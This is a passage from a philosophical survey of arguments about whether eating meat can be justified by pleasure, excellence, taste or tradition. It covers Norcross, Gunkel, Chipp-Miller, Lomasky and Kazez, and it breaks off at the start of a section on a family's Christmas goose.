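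Someone might also say that Fred intends his puppies to suffer, since suffering is how he gets the hormone, while farmers merely foresee suffering as a side effect of keeping costs down. According to the doctrine of double effect, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm that one foresees but does not intend. Norcross replies that the doctrine also requires a good effect large enough to outweigh the harm, and he denies that cheap meat is one, which is what a defender of taste disputes. In another reply that doesn't depend on this denial, he changes the story so that the hormone forms in a chemical reaction that requires pouring drain cleaner down a conscious puppy's throat. The agony is now only a side effect of the method, but Fred's conduct is no better.

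The difference people mention most often is that Fred hurts puppies, while the farmer hurts pigs and chickens. Norcross doubts that puppies have any morally important quality that all farm animals lack. Puppies may be cleverer than chickens, but it is far from clear that they are cleverer than pigs, and nobody would excuse Fred for choosing only stupid and disloyal puppies. People do feel more sympathy for dogs. Before the 2002 World Cup, several England footballers wrote to the South Korean government to protest at the treatment of dogs and cats raised for food, but they did not protest about English farms. But if sympathy settled the matter, Fred could make his actions acceptable by moving to a country where people felt less sympathy for dogs.

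One can also reject the premise that torturing the puppies is wrong, which Norcross calls the Texan's response. The Texan is so sure that factory farming is acceptable that he concludes that what Fred does in his basement must be too, and he attributes his own reluctance to eat puppies to sentiment. This is the reversal that Nozick warned about. It is logically consistent, but a diner who began by saying that the pleasure of meat is great enough to outweigh a serious harm now has to say that what happened to the puppies was hardly a serious harm.

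Norcross doesn't consider how much pleasure is at stake. Fred has lost one flavour, whereas a person who gives up meat loses something from a great many dishes. Suppose the accident had ruined all food for Fred for life. We would pity him more, though few of us would let him keep the cages. Now suppose that painlessly killing one puppy could permanently restore his enjoyment of food. Many people would at least hesitate to forbid this, and people who accept some animal experiments might allow it. The original case therefore strongly supports the claim that a week of chocolate can't justify six months of agony, but it doesn't prove that gustatory pleasure can never justify harming an animal. The meat eater still has to explain why his pleasure justifies the harm it requires when Fred's doesn't.

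He will find it easier if his meat comes from a farm where the animals live well, and Norcross leaves open whether eating such meat is permissible. Spelman, in *Against Eating Humanely-Raised Meat*, thinks the basic approach settles the question, and he modifies Fred's case to argue that eating humanely raised meat is wrong too.

### Dogfights and bullfights

Readers may distrust their reactions to a case as odd as Fred's. Jasmine Gunkel, in *Pleasures of the Flesh* (2023), prefers comparisons with real practices that most people already condemn, namely animal fighting and bestiality. When the American football player Michael Vick turned out to be running a dogfighting ring, the head of the league called his conduct "cruel and reprehensible", and the public broadly agreed. Gunkel argues against what she calls the Standard View, that both practices are wrong but eating animal products is not.

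Gunkel compares eating meat with both dogfighting and using animals for sex because a meat eater could easily dismiss either comparison alone. The meat eater might say that dogfighting is wrong because of the cruel wish to see animals hurt, but people who use animals for sex may have no such wish, and most of us condemn them anyway. The meat eater might also say that sex is what makes the second practice wrong, but dogfighting isn't sexual. Gunkel thinks a simpler principle explains why both are wrong when they do serious harm: it is bad to cause great suffering without good reason. The meat eater then needs a good reason that the dogfighter couldn't equally give.

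A meat eater might say that he only wants a nice dinner and doesn't intend any animal to suffer, but a spectator at a dogfight could similarly say that he only wants an exciting evening. Gunkel notes that a generation of children grew up enjoying the battles in Pokémon while feeling real affection for the creatures. Unlike the diner, who enjoys something that comes after the harm, the spectator enjoys watching the harm itself. But we would also think badly of a man who bought a ticket to a dogfight and went in only when it was over, to enjoy the sight of blood and torn flesh.

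The parallel seems weaker than Gunkel allows. The latecomer surely repels us because he enjoys the gore itself, while most people who enjoy a steak would enjoy it just as much if it had been grown in a vat. Nozick's man with the bat is more like them, because the cow adds nothing to his enjoyment. But Gunkel's comparison works well against the excuse that a single buyer makes no difference. She grants that philosophers dispute calculations like Norcross's of that buyer's effect, but points out that few people would think it acceptable to bet on dogfights just because the fights would happen anyway.

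The most important defence here is that the pleasure of eating meat outweighs the harm. Gunkel finds this very hard to believe of a sow that spends her life unable to turn around. Even when a hen lives well, Gunkel doubts that the extra pleasure a family gets from a chicken dinner over a vegan one exceeds the pleasure the hen would have got from all her remaining meals. If outweighing the harm could justify eating meat, it could also justify a dogfight that enough people paid to watch online and enjoyed. Nozick raised a similar worry by imagining people as "utility devourers", who always gain far more from sacrificing an animal than the animal loses. A rule that allowed every sacrifice with a net gain would then allow nearly all of them, which he thought would make animals too subordinate to people.

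Bullfighting is the most awkward comparison for a defence that appeals to art. Gunkel observes that it has many artistic elements, as cooking does. Someone who thinks those elements don't justify harming the bull can't assume that the art of cooking justifies harming a calf. Bullfighting also has cultural importance, and Spain's constitutional court cited the country's cultural heritage when it struck down Catalonia's ban in 2016. Someone who grew up going to bullfights with his family may feel shut out if he stops. Gunkel accepts that giving up animal products can be similarly isolating, though she thinks people exaggerate this, and she allows that a person who would otherwise be badly left out might have an excuse for occasional lapses. But she denies that a wrong becomes permissible once a community has practised it for a few generations.

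### Equal pleasures and equal harms

All these arguments invite the meat eater to keep hunting for a difference, and he can always hope to find one tomorrow. Aaron Chipp-Miller (2025), in *An Unwelcome Implication for Omnivores?*, published in the journal *Utilitas*, tries to end the search with a proof. It rests on two principles:

- **Equality of pleasures:** if an act is permissible for the sake of one kind of pleasure, the same act is permissible for the sake of an equal or greater amount of any other kind, sadistic pleasure excepted.
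- **Equivalent harms:** if an act is permissible as a way of achieving some end, so is any other act that achieves the same end and harms nobody more, as long as the people or animals affected have consented to both acts or to neither.

Chipp-Miller illustrates the principle about pleasures with flowers. If I may grind up flowers from your garden because I like the smell, I may also do it because I like the colour. Perhaps I may do neither, but the kind of pleasure makes no difference. He compares pleasure to the money in a wallet, which buys the same things whether it is in large notes or small ones. For the principle about harms, he imagines being entitled to kill an intruder to protect his family. If he could stop the intruder just as well by dropping him through a trapdoor into a net, he must be entitled to do that too.

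He then describes three societies. In the first, people raise, kill and eat animals because they enjoy the taste (practice A). In the second, people treat the same number of animals in exactly the same way, but they have an unusual constitution, so eating meat gives them an equal amount of sexual pleasure instead (practice B). In the third, people don't eat animals but use them for sex, and they get as much pleasure as the people in practice B and do no more harm (practice C).

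1. If A is permissible, B is permissible (by the equality of pleasures).
2. If B is permissible, then C is permissible, provided that it harms nobody more than B does (by equivalent harms).
3. So if A is permissible, C is permissible, provided that it harms nobody more than B does.

Practice B involves the same acts as A and the same pleasure as C, so that only one thing changes at a time. Chipp-Miller expects readers to find C unacceptable and to conclude that A is unacceptable as well.

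The proof would be of no use if C always did more harm than raising animals for food. To make the comparison harder for his own argument, Chipp-Miller imagines ideal farms, where animals live normally and die without pain. He argues that some sexual acts with animals do them little or no harm, whereas even a painless death deprives a cow of perhaps twenty good years. Some philosophers reply that an animal lives from moment to moment and has no stake in its own future. But in one experiment, pigs learned which of two crates meant longer confinement and came to prefer the other. Chipp-Miller also argues that if a dog had no stake in its future, an operation that caused it a month of discomfort but gave it five more good years would be like hurting one dog to benefit another, and nobody thinks of veterinary care that way. If death is a serious harm, then even a fairly harmful version of C would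 be permissible if ideal farming were.

An obvious objection is that people farm animals for food, jobs and shared customs as well as for taste. Bramble (2016) counts the claim that meat is far more than a trivial good among the main objections to the case against eating it. Chipp-Miller replies that we should distinguish what a practice does from why people choose it over the alternatives. In rich countries, farming without animals could also provide food, jobs and customs, so people there choose meat mostly because they like it. This is convincing for protein and jobs but less so for customs, since families who serve a whole turkey at Thanksgiving may not regard another dish as the same custom.

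His other reply doesn't depend on whether customs are replaceable. He supposes that the society that practises C has customs too. Its practice might be central to holidays and bring friends together, and its members might mind losing it as much as other people would mind losing the turkey. Custom would then support C as much as it supports eating meat. To resist this, a defender of meat would have to say that meat-eating customs are worth more than the other society's, for some reason other than being the defender's own.

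### Whether the kind of pleasure matters

Chipp-Miller thinks that anyone who rejects the equality of pleasures must explain when and why one kind of pleasure is worth more than another. He also argues for the equality of pleasures with an example in which a man tricks a woman into sleeping with him by pretending to share her politics. When confronted, the man says that what he did was not as bad as it looked, because sex gives him the pleasure of eating rich chocolate cake. This defense is absurd, and Chipp-Miller thinks the best explanation is that the kind of pleasure an act gives never affects what that pleasure can justify.

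A better explanation is that pleasure obtained by deceiving someone in this way is a cancelled reason, one that doesn't count in favour of the deception at all. The case seems to show this because it wouldn't help the man to say instead that he enjoyed himself twice as much as other men would have, even though Chipp-Miller believes that the amount of pleasure matters. If this explanation is right, the case isn't evidence of how different kinds of pleasure compare when they do count.

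For that, we need an act that might be permissible. Suppose an organist's practising disturbs some bats that roost above the pipes. She may love the fugue she is playing, or just the tingling that the low notes send through the bench. The act is the same either way, and we can suppose the pleasure is equally great. Some people will still feel that the fugue gives her a slightly better excuse because, unlike a tingling bench, it deserves her attention. This is the idea of narrow aesthetic value, and it gives Chipp-Miller the kind of explanation he asked for. The philosopher Jean Kazez, for one, denies that the taste of food is trivial.

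Chipp-Miller's exception for sadistic pleasure makes this harder to dismiss. He excludes such pleasure from his principle because its object, another's suffering, plausibly makes it bad in itself. But if a pleasure's object can make it worse, it is unclear why the object of another pleasure couldn't make that one better. He compares his principle to the claim that everyone except God has limited power, which isn't weakened by its exception because God really is a special case. This is a fair defence of having one exception, but it doesn't rule out others.

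So the step from A to B isn't secure, but this helps a defender of meat less than he might hope. Diners who eat burgers quickly without paying attention get no extra justification, and most meat is food of that sort. A diner who studies every course may get some. But a lover of bullfighting also pays close attention, compares matadors, and thinks people who see no beauty in it are missing something. If narrow aesthetic value gives a pleasure more justifying force, it does so for bullfighting as well as for fine dining. To accept fine dining and condemn bullfighting, a person would need to show that fine cooking gains more from meat, or harms the animals less.

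### Wrongs that harm nobody

Chipp-Miller's definition of harm creates a problem for the principle of equivalent harms. He takes it from the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, for whom a harm is a setback to someone's interests that results from a wrongful act. A person who beats a rival to a job by being better at it, for example, doesn't harm the rival. If practice B is permissible, then killing the animals isn't wrongful, so by this definition it doesn't harm them. Practice C can then harm them no more than B does only if it doesn't harm them at all. So to apply the principle to a practice that sets back animals' interests, one must already know that the practice isn't wrong, which is what the proof was meant to settle.

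Counting every setback as a harm, wrongful or not, would remove the circularity but make the principle false. I could get a job you wanted by giving a better interview or by deleting your application. My aim and your loss are the same in both cases, but only giving the better interview is permissible.

A better fix is to count a setback as a harm if there is a moral reason against causing it, even if something else outweighs that reason. Killing an animal is then a harm whether or not it is justified. Deleting the application is also a harm, but doing well in an interview is not. With this definition, the principle gives sensible results in both cases, and the proof works.

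This view still implies that an act can't be wrong unless it sets back somebody's interests, and Chipp-Miller acknowledges that some readers will disagree. He considers a man who borrows his neighbour's lawnmower without asking. The neighbour never finds out and the mower isn't damaged. If only pleasure and suffering affect our interests, the man has done nothing wrong. But most of us also have an interest in controlling our own property, and the borrower has set that interest back. Chipp-Miller advises taking a broad view of our interests before deciding that a wrong is harmless.

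A critic can block the proof on either a broad or a narrow view. A broad view makes it harder to establish that C does no more harm than B. If people can have interests that someone violates without their noticing, perhaps animals can too, and the critic might say that a cow has an interest in not being used for sex, whether or not she minds. On a narrow view, the critic can say that C is wrong even when it harms nobody.

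But he may not be able to limit the argument to that case and go on eating meat for pleasure. If using a cow in a way she doesn't notice can violate her interests or her dignity, killing her and carving her up probably does too. *A Novel Argument for Vegetarianism?* argues that eating an animal disrespects its corpse. This objection doesn't rely on the wrong of inflicting death or suffering, so it would apply even if the animal had died of old age. Nozick's later work also counts against eating meat. According to Milburn, Nozick came to think that animals are valuable for the way they unify diverse elements, an idea he took from aesthetics, and that people's lives gain meaning when they respond to valuable things as those things deserve. Milburn infers that on this view a vegan's life is, other things being equal, more meaningful than a meat eater's.

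The critic might instead say that sex with animals degrades the people who do it. The philosopher Neil Levy argues that the boundary between species is part of our identity as human beings, so someone who crosses it in this way becomes harder to accept as a full member of the community. Chipp-Miller replies that members of the other society could say the same about us. They might have built their identity on never killing an animal, and be revolted that anyone would do it for a flavour. Levy concludes only that we have good reason to keep to the boundary as things stand, not that crossing it is immoral in itself.

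## The case that good eating is part of an excellent life

Lomasky thinks that eating well is part of an excellent life and that meat contributes a great deal to eating well, so he denies that meat is a small extra. Nobody's life is much poorer for never swinging a bat made of bone, and comparing meat to pleasures like that one is persuasive partly because it treats meat as a small extra too.

Bramble (2016), in *The Case Against Meat*, states the argument that people should stop raising and killing animals for food because it is extremely bad for the animals and only trivially good for human beings. Lomasky rejects both premises. He thinks critics underestimate how much meat contributes to human lives and overestimate how much farming harms animals.

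1. Eating well is part of an excellent human life.
2. Meat contributes a great deal to eating well.
3. People who care little for food are poor judges of how much it contributes, so we should discount their low estimates.
4. Farming harms animals much less than its critics believe.
5. If a practice contributes a great deal to excellent lives and does animals fairly little harm, it is not wrong.
6. So eating meat is not wrong.

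Someone who believes animals have a right not to be killed will reject the fifth premise, that a large benefit can justify a small harm. But many critics of meat could accept it. They disagree with Lomasky about how large the benefit and the harm are.

### Excellence and pleasure

Lomasky has a good reason to appeal to excellence rather than just enjoyment. Under hedonistic utilitarianism, we should produce as much pleasure and as little pain as possible, which seems to justify torturing one person if enough sadists enjoy watching. Lomasky calls this the theory's "normative promiscuity". A defence of meat based on the amount of pleasure would also seem to justify a dogfight with a large enough audience. Excellence is a more selective standard, because the sadists aren't living well however much they enjoy themselves.

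He refers to Aristotle, who remarked that nearly everyone identifies the highest good with living well, and that people then disagree about what living well involves. For Lomasky it involves the table. Every so often, he says, television shows a grinning centenarian who credits his age to daily work in the fields and a diet of nothing richer than goat's milk, and one begins to doubt the value of living so long. (Perfectionism in political philosophy also starts from the idea that excellence is good in itself, but Lomasky needs only a claim about how well a person's own life goes.)

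A standard that excludes sadists' pleasures also excludes much of the meat people eat. Huemer, in *Dialogues on Ethical Vegetarianism*, puts the average American's consumption at 31 land animals a year. Someone who ate an excellent roast chicken once a month would need at most twelve. Most of the rest go into nuggets and sandwiches that few people would count among the things that made their lives go well. Lomasky could plausibly answer that a palate needs regular exercise, as a pianist's fingers do, but good food without meat, such as mushrooms, also exercises it.

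Restraint can also be excellent. Lomasky discusses Augustine, the early Christian bishop, who describes in his *Confessions* how he tried to take food only as a sort of medicine. Lomasky leaves open whether Augustine's life was a mistake if his God doesn't exist, but he suggests that the intellectual weight of Augustine's thought may vindicate his way of life even if the arguments are unsound. A vegetarian could defend her life in the same way. And if she is right about animals, her life has an excellence that the gourmet's lacks, so we can't assume that the gourmet lives better.

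### The tone-deaf and the indifferent

People who hear Lomasky sing think he is tone deaf, but he says a person who gets little from music can still understand that there is a great deal to get. He argues that people who can't be bothered with food should likewise accept that they have a disability, which is "not an epistemically authoritative peak from which to pronounce judgment".

This is a fair reply to anyone who concludes that food doesn't matter much because they are indifferent to it. But plenty of people who argue against eating meat enjoy it, or once did. And although people who are indifferent to food should probably take others' word for how good it can be, they can still judge the harm to animals.

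Lomasky is less ready to trust sensitive judges when the subject is animals. He says that people who imagine being a cooped-up bird or a steer awaiting slaughter will understandably shudder, but that such reactions are weak evidence. The meat eater in Huemer's dialogue goes further, suspecting that ethicists who take animals seriously are soft-hearted animal lovers biased by their affection. Huemer says in a note that Lomasky has similar thoughts. The vegetarian in the dialogue replies that those ethicists could also accuse the meat eater of bias, because he wants to eat meat.

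People are well placed to report their own pleasure in food, whereas someone distressed by a hen's treatment can only infer what the hen feels. But this is a reason to learn more about hens, and people who care about them are more likely to have done so. If indifference to food makes someone a poor judge of food, indifference to animals should also make someone a poor judge of how their lives go. The best judge of whether aesthetic value can justify eating meat would then be someone who loves eating it and also loves animals.

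### Mill's competent judges

Lomasky quotes John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism* for a more exact account of who should judge. Critics had said that a philosophy that makes pleasure the only good is fit for pigs. Mill answered that pleasures differ in quality as well as amount, and that we can learn which of two is better by asking people who know both. If they disagree, the majority decides.

Mill also considered a stronger preference, where people who know two pleasures wouldn't give up one for any amount of the other. In that case, he argued, the preferred pleasure is so much higher in quality that the quantity of the other hardly matters. He thought the pleasures of thought, feeling and imagination are superior in this way to those of mere sensation. He wrote that it is better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied, and that if the fool disagrees, it is because he knows only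 his own side of the question.

Vegetarians who grew up eating meat, at least those who eat well, know both diets and have chosen the meatless one. This counts against Lomasky, although the test seems at first to favor him because nearly all meat eaters have eaten meals without meat and still eat meat. A person who has had cheese sandwiches and the occasional plate of pasta doesn't know what a good cook can do without meat over several years.

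Their choice doesn't settle the matter in the vegetarians' favor, because Mill's judges must compare the pleasures "apart from" their "moral attributes" and their consequences. A woman who gave up bacon for the sake of pigs may still like it more than lentils. We would have to ask her which she would rather eat if bacon could be made without harming pigs. Many vegetarians would probably pick the bacon. Others have come to find the smell disgusting, and it is hard to say whether their palates have improved or merely changed.

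Former vegetarians also know both diets, and their moral scruples have evidently not stopped them from eating meat again. But many may have gone back for their health or to keep the peace at home, not for the taste. Those who gave up meat as children may also have tried only the vegetarian food their parents cooked. So nobody has yet polled people in the way Mill's test requires.

Suppose somebody ran Mill's test and meat won easily. Because the test sets aside the vegetarian's scruples, the result would show only which pleasure is better if we ignore how people get it, and getting meat involves an animal's suffering and death. Mill's judges also compare two pleasures they have experienced themselves. No judge has lived as a broiler chicken, so no panel can compare the pleasure of the dinner with the harm to the bird.

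A bare majority wouldn't show that meat is much better, either. For that, Lomasky would need something like Mill's stronger result, and he surely wouldn't get it for meat. Hardly anyone who had to choose would pick a lifetime of only meat over a lifetime of every other food and drink, including bread, cheese, fruit, chocolate and wine.

Mill is an unlikely source of support for gourmet eating. Jean Kazez, a philosopher at Southern Methodist University, remarks in The Philosophers' Magazine that Mill ranked "animal pleasures", such as enjoying good smells and tastes, below the pleasures of opera and mathematical proof, and that writers on animal ethics are especially inclined to do the same. Lomasky can reply that "eating well is not reducible to the sense of taste". A Thanksgiving dinner engages the imagination and the affections, which Mill ranked highly. But the more a meal's value comes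 from the company and what the food stands for, the less obvious it is that the food has to be meat.

### What people lose by giving up meat

Michael Gill, a vegetarian philosopher at the University of Arizona, refereed Lomasky's essay anonymously, and the journal published his reply alongside it. In *On Eating Animals*, Gill (2014) accepts that gastronomic experiences can enrich our lives, but argues that a person can have the flourishing that comes from eating well without eating animals.

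Lomasky's argument doesn't require meat to be indispensable to an excellent life. No single art is, yet we would still think that someone who had to give up music had lost a great deal. But given Gill's point, giving up meat is more like giving up the piano and keeping every other instrument. A music lover who did that would lose some of the best music there is, and might miss it badly, but she would still have music in her life.

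Lomasky argues that substitutes for meat are poor, citing tofurkey, a soy-and-wheat product that some vegetarians serve at Thanksgiving. He grants that it cooks more evenly than turkey, but finds it barely worth eating and an even worse symbol of plenty. He may be right about tofurkey, but the marginal gain from meat depends on how it compares with the best meal without meat, which is seldom an imitation turkey. Quartz's *The philosophical case for going vegan is about pleasure not preachiness* mentions restaurants such as Millennium in Oakland and Terre à Terre in Brighton, and dishes like a seared chestnut polenta cake with three kinds of mushroom.

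Lomasky partly concedes that vegetarians can eat well. He complains that authors put the word "vegetarian" in the titles of vegetable cookbooks, as though the recipes suited only people who had taken "a vow of culinary abnegation". If those recipes are good enough for everyone, someone who cooks nothing else can't be eating very badly.

A better argument for his view is that omnivores can eat everything vegetarians eat, and meat as well, so their choice is always at least as wide. This is true, but the extra choice is worth fairly little to someone in a city with good markets and a few good restaurants. She eats about a thousand meals a year, and the city offers more excellent meatless dishes than she could get through. Wider choice is worth much more to someone who lives where the only vegetarian option is a cheese omelette, or who loves a cuisine that uses pork in nearly everything.

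A defender might focus on the cook instead of the diner, and argue that cooking meat well is an artistic achievement of the sort that gives a life meaning. A woman who has spent twenty years learning to smoke brisket, for example, can judge the fire by its smell and feel through the paper when the meat is tender. If she stopped, she would lose a craft that matters much more to her life than a flavour does, and the apprentices she might have taught would lose the chance to learn it from her.

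An ivory carver could make the same argument about tusks. Many people admire his carvings and still want the ivory trade to end. They expect him to work in wood, even though it will never take the same polish, because they don't think the achievement justifies what happens to elephants. The comparison isn't perfect, since elephants are scarce and cattle are not, but many people would object to the trade's cruelty even if elephants were common. So the value of an art doesn't settle what its practitioners may do to get their materials.

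The place of good eating in an excellent life gives people a reason to preserve the art of cooking meat. A cook who smokes brisket can buy from a farm that treats its cattle well, and some of her skill at slow smoking will carry over to other ingredients. How much carries over depends on the dish. Leaving the sausage out of a gumbo probably changes the dish less than replacing the beef in a smoked brisket.

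### Why taste may not be trivial

*The Taste Question in Animal Ethics* (Kazez, 2017) defends the importance of food without claiming that meat is part of an excellent life. It argues against vegans who assume that taste is a trivial pleasure and conclude that harming animals for it is obviously "unnecessary".

Whether the harm of eating meat is unnecessary depends on how we define the word. If a harm is necessary only when somebody would die without it, then most of the harm people do to animals is unnecessary, including testing migraine treatments on them. But if a harm is necessary whenever it is the only way to get what someone wants, then even dogfighting is necessary, because people can't enjoy dogfights without it. A useful definition between these might be that a harm is necessary if it serves an important enough purpose and no less harmful way of serving that purpose is available.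 On this definition, pointing out that people survive without meat isn't enough to show that the harm is unnecessary. Critics of meat eating also have to show that the taste of meat isn't important enough, which is the role of the claim that taste is trivial.

Kazez tests that claim in the magazine by asking whether it would really be a trivial misfortune if all your food tasted like cardboard or oatmeal. The coronavirus later caused a similar loss for many people by destroying their sense of smell, in some cases persistently. According to the newspaper report she cites, people with the condition lost interest in eating and sometimes in company, and spoke of feeling cut off. One said it was "like I don't exist", and another constantly smelled corn chips.

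Kazez considers several lofty explanations of why this is so upsetting. Flavours bring back childhood and tie us to a culture, and tasting an apple is a more intimate encounter with it than seeing it on a tree. She sees some truth in these explanations, but suspects that people mainly miss how good things used to taste. If so, the pleasure matters in its own right, and Lomasky didn't need to make food into something grander in his defence. Kazez also concludes that it matters when prisons or care homes serve horrible food.

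This argument is convincing about taste as a whole but much weaker about meat, because a person who loses her sense of smell also loses the pleasure of coffee, toast and strawberries, which a vegetarian keeps. Her misery is the most that a vegetarian could suffer from giving up meat, and the actual loss is presumably a small part of that.

Kazez (2009) had made a similar comparison years earlier in a blog post, *The Matter of Taste*. She describes a dinner at a vegan restaurant in New York where the starters were delicious but the barbecued seitan, a wheat gluten dish, looked and smelled like excrement. She went elsewhere for a non-vegan dessert. The meal led her to alter Norcross's story of Fred, who loses the taste of chocolate in an accident and tortures puppies to recover it. She asks us to suppose that the accident had made all his food taste like cardboard, or like that seitan.

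She answered then that Fred would still be wrong to torture the puppies, though we would sympathise with him much more. She thought becoming vegan was a greater loss than giving up chocolate, because animal ingredients are in so many dishes, but a smaller loss than eating cardboard for life. When readers pressed her in the comments, she called the case puzzling and declined to insist on her solution.

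By 2017 she had concluded that harming animals for the sake of taste is not always unnecessary. This goes further than sympathy, since a necessary harm may be permissible and not merely forgivable. But her claim would be true even if taste justified only slight harms, or justified serious ones only for people who would otherwise get almost no pleasure from food. It doesn't imply that taste justifies the ordinary purchase of a chicken from an intensive farm.

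She also considers character and concludes that vegans are often, though not always, praiseworthy. This fits the idea that taste can justify eating animal products without requiring it. If the loss of a real pleasure makes it permissible to eat some animal products, someone who gives them up anyway does more than she has to, like the man with a bad back who carries his friend's boxes. Someone who thinks eating meat is plainly wrong can praise vegans too, but more in the way we praise a person for keeping a promise that was hard to keep.

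Her approach also makes the justification depend on who is eating. She says that she likes meat, while her husband and daughter don't especially. If losing the taste of meat justifies the harm, she has a better defence for eating the same pork chop than they do, and a man who barely notices what he eats has almost none. So the people Lomasky compares to the tone-deaf, who may be bad judges of what meat is worth, also have the least excuse for eating it.

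Kazez still does not accept Lomasky's conclusion. She notes that the kinder dish sometimes tastes better, in which case taste gives no reason to eat the animal. If the difference is small, the answer also seems easy to her. Where the difference is stark, she thinks the question is harder, because we must decide how much that seriously matters to us we should give up out of respect and compassion for other animals. A critic of meat who adopts Bramble's word "trivially" can skip that question. But the critic does not need the word, because a serious good may still be far too small to justify an extremely serious harm.

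### How bad farming is for the animals

The case then depends on the harm to animals, about which Lomasky and Gill disagree even more sharply. Lomasky thinks animals can have lives that are good on balance under much of what people call factory farming. Gill argues that it would be better for animals on factory farms never to have been born. McMahan (2019), in *Eating meat*, agrees with Gill about the conditions, and describes animals in filthy, crowded sheds who suffer more or less continuously until a final period of terror at slaughter.

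The case against intensive farming doesn't depend on undercover films. Lomasky's complaint about them is reasonable, since activists have a motive to release the worst footage, but farmers who aren't unusually cruel still routinely dock tails and raise chickens too heavy for their own bones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that egg farms have no use for male chicks and kill them at birth or soon afterwards.

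His warning about the shudder is also partly right. A person who imagines himself in a cage may imagine boredom or dread that a hen doesn't feel, but he may just as easily leave out something she does feel, such as a frustrated urge to scratch the ground. The shudder is therefore weak evidence, but that is no reason to think the true figure is lower.

The evidence suggests that people in general underestimate the harm to farmed animals. Jones (2023), in *Foodie Culture*, cites a 2017 study in which 58% of American adults thought that farmed animals are treated well. The study suggests that these people either know too little about the industry or refuse to accept what they have heard. Lomasky is arguing against committed vegetarians, who may well overestimate the harm, but the typical diner doesn't seem to need his correction.

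He also observes that the usual alternative for a male calf raised for veal is immediate slaughter, so raising the calf for veal gives it some extra months of life. But this is good for the calf only if those months are worth living, which is the point in dispute. The comparison also holds only if dairy farmers will go on breeding calves they don't want.

Most philosophers who defend eating meat would not go as far as Lomasky here. *Still Against Veganism*, published in Daily Philosophy, suggests that animals on humane farms may have the best lives of any animals, better even than pets, but says of factory farming that the "whole business should be ended". The philosopher Andy Lamey reviewed a collection of essays on eating meat and found that none of the papers defending meat-eating endorsed factory farming.

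### Whether farmed animals gain by existing

Lomasky's low estimate of the harm relies partly on the argument that farmed animals benefit from farming because they would not otherwise have lived. The Victorian critic Leslie Stephen gave a version of this argument in 1896, when he wrote, "The pig has a stronger interest than any one in the demand for bacon." He thought the pig's privileges were worth an early death. Philosophers call this argument the logic of the larder, and Lamey (2024) traces its later history in *New Omnivorism*.

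The argument greatly changes the balance of benefit and harm. Suppose a pig has six mostly pleasant months and is then slaughtered. Lomasky counts those months as a gain because he compares them with the pig never having existed, while a critic who compares the pig's death with its continued life counts the years it loses.

One might object that existing can't make a pig better off, because a pig who never exists isn't missing anything. Lamey notes that Stephen's word "advantage" implies a comparison. But Gill can't easily use this objection, because he says that factory-farmed animals would have been better off unborn, which seems to involve the same comparison. Podgorski, in *The Diner's Defence*, answers the objection with an idea from the philosophers Derek Parfit and Jeff McMahan. A good life may be good for the one who lives it, and a miserable life bad, even if the animal would otherwise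 have had no level of welfare at all.

Podgorski rejects Lomasky's argument on other grounds. His case resembles Nozick's, in which a couple want a child in order to eat it. Podgorski imagines parents who treat their first two children lovingly but have more only because they enjoy beating them. They kill these later children once they are old enough to fight back, but beat them rarely enough that the children are glad to be alive. If farmers are excused because their animals would not otherwise have existed, the same reasoning seems to excuse these parents.

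Lomasky answers cases like this by saying that human beings, unlike animals, have a right not to be killed, which nobody may violate even for the person's own good. Podgorski finds this answer precarious. The defender needs the argument from existence only if animals have interests that we must respect, and he can keep it from applying to children only if animals lack exactly the rights that protect children. That is possible, but the defense then depends mostly on a disputed claim about rights, and the pig's supposed good bargain adds little.

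Podgorski also takes a more direct reply from Bramble. A farmer brings an animal into existence and then treats it in a certain way. Being born was good for Theodore, one of the unlucky children in Podgorski's example, but his parents don't need to hit him this afternoon for him to have been born. In the same way, once the pig is alive, the farmer could give it more room and a longer life, and the pig's existence doesn't justify withholding them.

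Zangwill (2021), in *Our Moral Duty to Eat Meat*, draws a much stronger conclusion from the benefits of existence. He argues that we have a duty to eat animals when doing so is part of a long-standing practice that has benefited animals of that kind by giving them good lives. He thinks we have duties to animals with whom we live in mutual dependence, much as we have duties to friends. If he is right, the pleasure of meat hardly matters, and even a person who dislikes mutton ought to help keep the practice going. Zangwill suggests that some people who refuse meat because they dislike the taste are putting self-interest before morality.

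Kappes (2022), in *Feeding Trolls*, replies that the duty Zangwill officially defends is only pro tanto and applies only to animals with good lives. Zangwill estimates that these animals may account for as little as 5% of meat production, and he supports this mainly by pointing to sheep in New Zealand. Kappes also objects that Zangwill neglects the badness of killing and ignores better ways of benefiting the same animals. If we owe sheep something as we owe it to our friends, we could presumably keep fewer of them and let them grow old.

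Podgorski thinks the argument from existence can still excuse the person who buys the meat, even though it fails to excuse the farmer, who can treat a pig better without preventing its existence. A shopper's purchase slightly raises the demand for pork. Agricultural economists whom Podgorski cites estimate that each extra pound of meat a person eats raises production by about 0.7 pounds. But the shopper can't choose how farmers treat the extra pigs they breed in response, which will either live under that treatment or not exist. If those pigs have lives worth living, she has not made things worse for them.

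If this defence works, the dispute over excellence is largely irrelevant. Podgorski grants that the benefits of eating meat are incomparably less important than the harms that farmed animals suffer, but on his argument even a mild liking for ham would be enough to justify buying it. The argument covers only animals whose lives are worth living, though, and he thinks most existing farms almost certainly don't give animals such lives. A diner who buys from those farms can't appeal to the pigs' interest in being born, so she would have to justify her purchase by the ham's value to her alone.

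## Tradition, identity and culinary heritage

Many people would say that some of the meat they eat matters to others too, because it belongs to their family or their country. Suppose Anna's family has eaten roast goose every Christmas for as long as anyone can remember. Her grandmother, who died three years ago, stuffed the bird with apples and prunes. She taught Anna to prick the skin so the fat runs out, and to save it for the potatoes. This year, after reading about how farmed birds live and die, Anna suggests a chestnut and mushroom pie instead. Her brother Martin says it wouldn't be Christmas without the goose.

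Martin could set out his case as follows.

1. Eating goose at Christmas holds the family together and connects it to its past.
2. The family would lose much of this if it gave up the goose.
3. That loss matters more than the harm to one goose a year.
4. So the family may go on eating goose at Christmas.

In his survey of food ethics, Bramble reports that defenders of this kind of argument see "huge costs" in cutting links with the past. Whether they are right depends largely on the second premise. A traditional dish can give people a flavour, a sense of belonging, a way of remembering the dead and a craft to hand on, and some of these goods depend on the goose more than others do.

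### What the family would lose

Martin may simply love goose. No pie tastes like it, and a family that eats it once a year probably enjoys it more because of the wait. This argument rests on the pleasure of eating goose, and the age of the custom does not strengthen it. Martin also goes without goose for the rest of the year and never complains, so flavour is unlikely to be his main concern.

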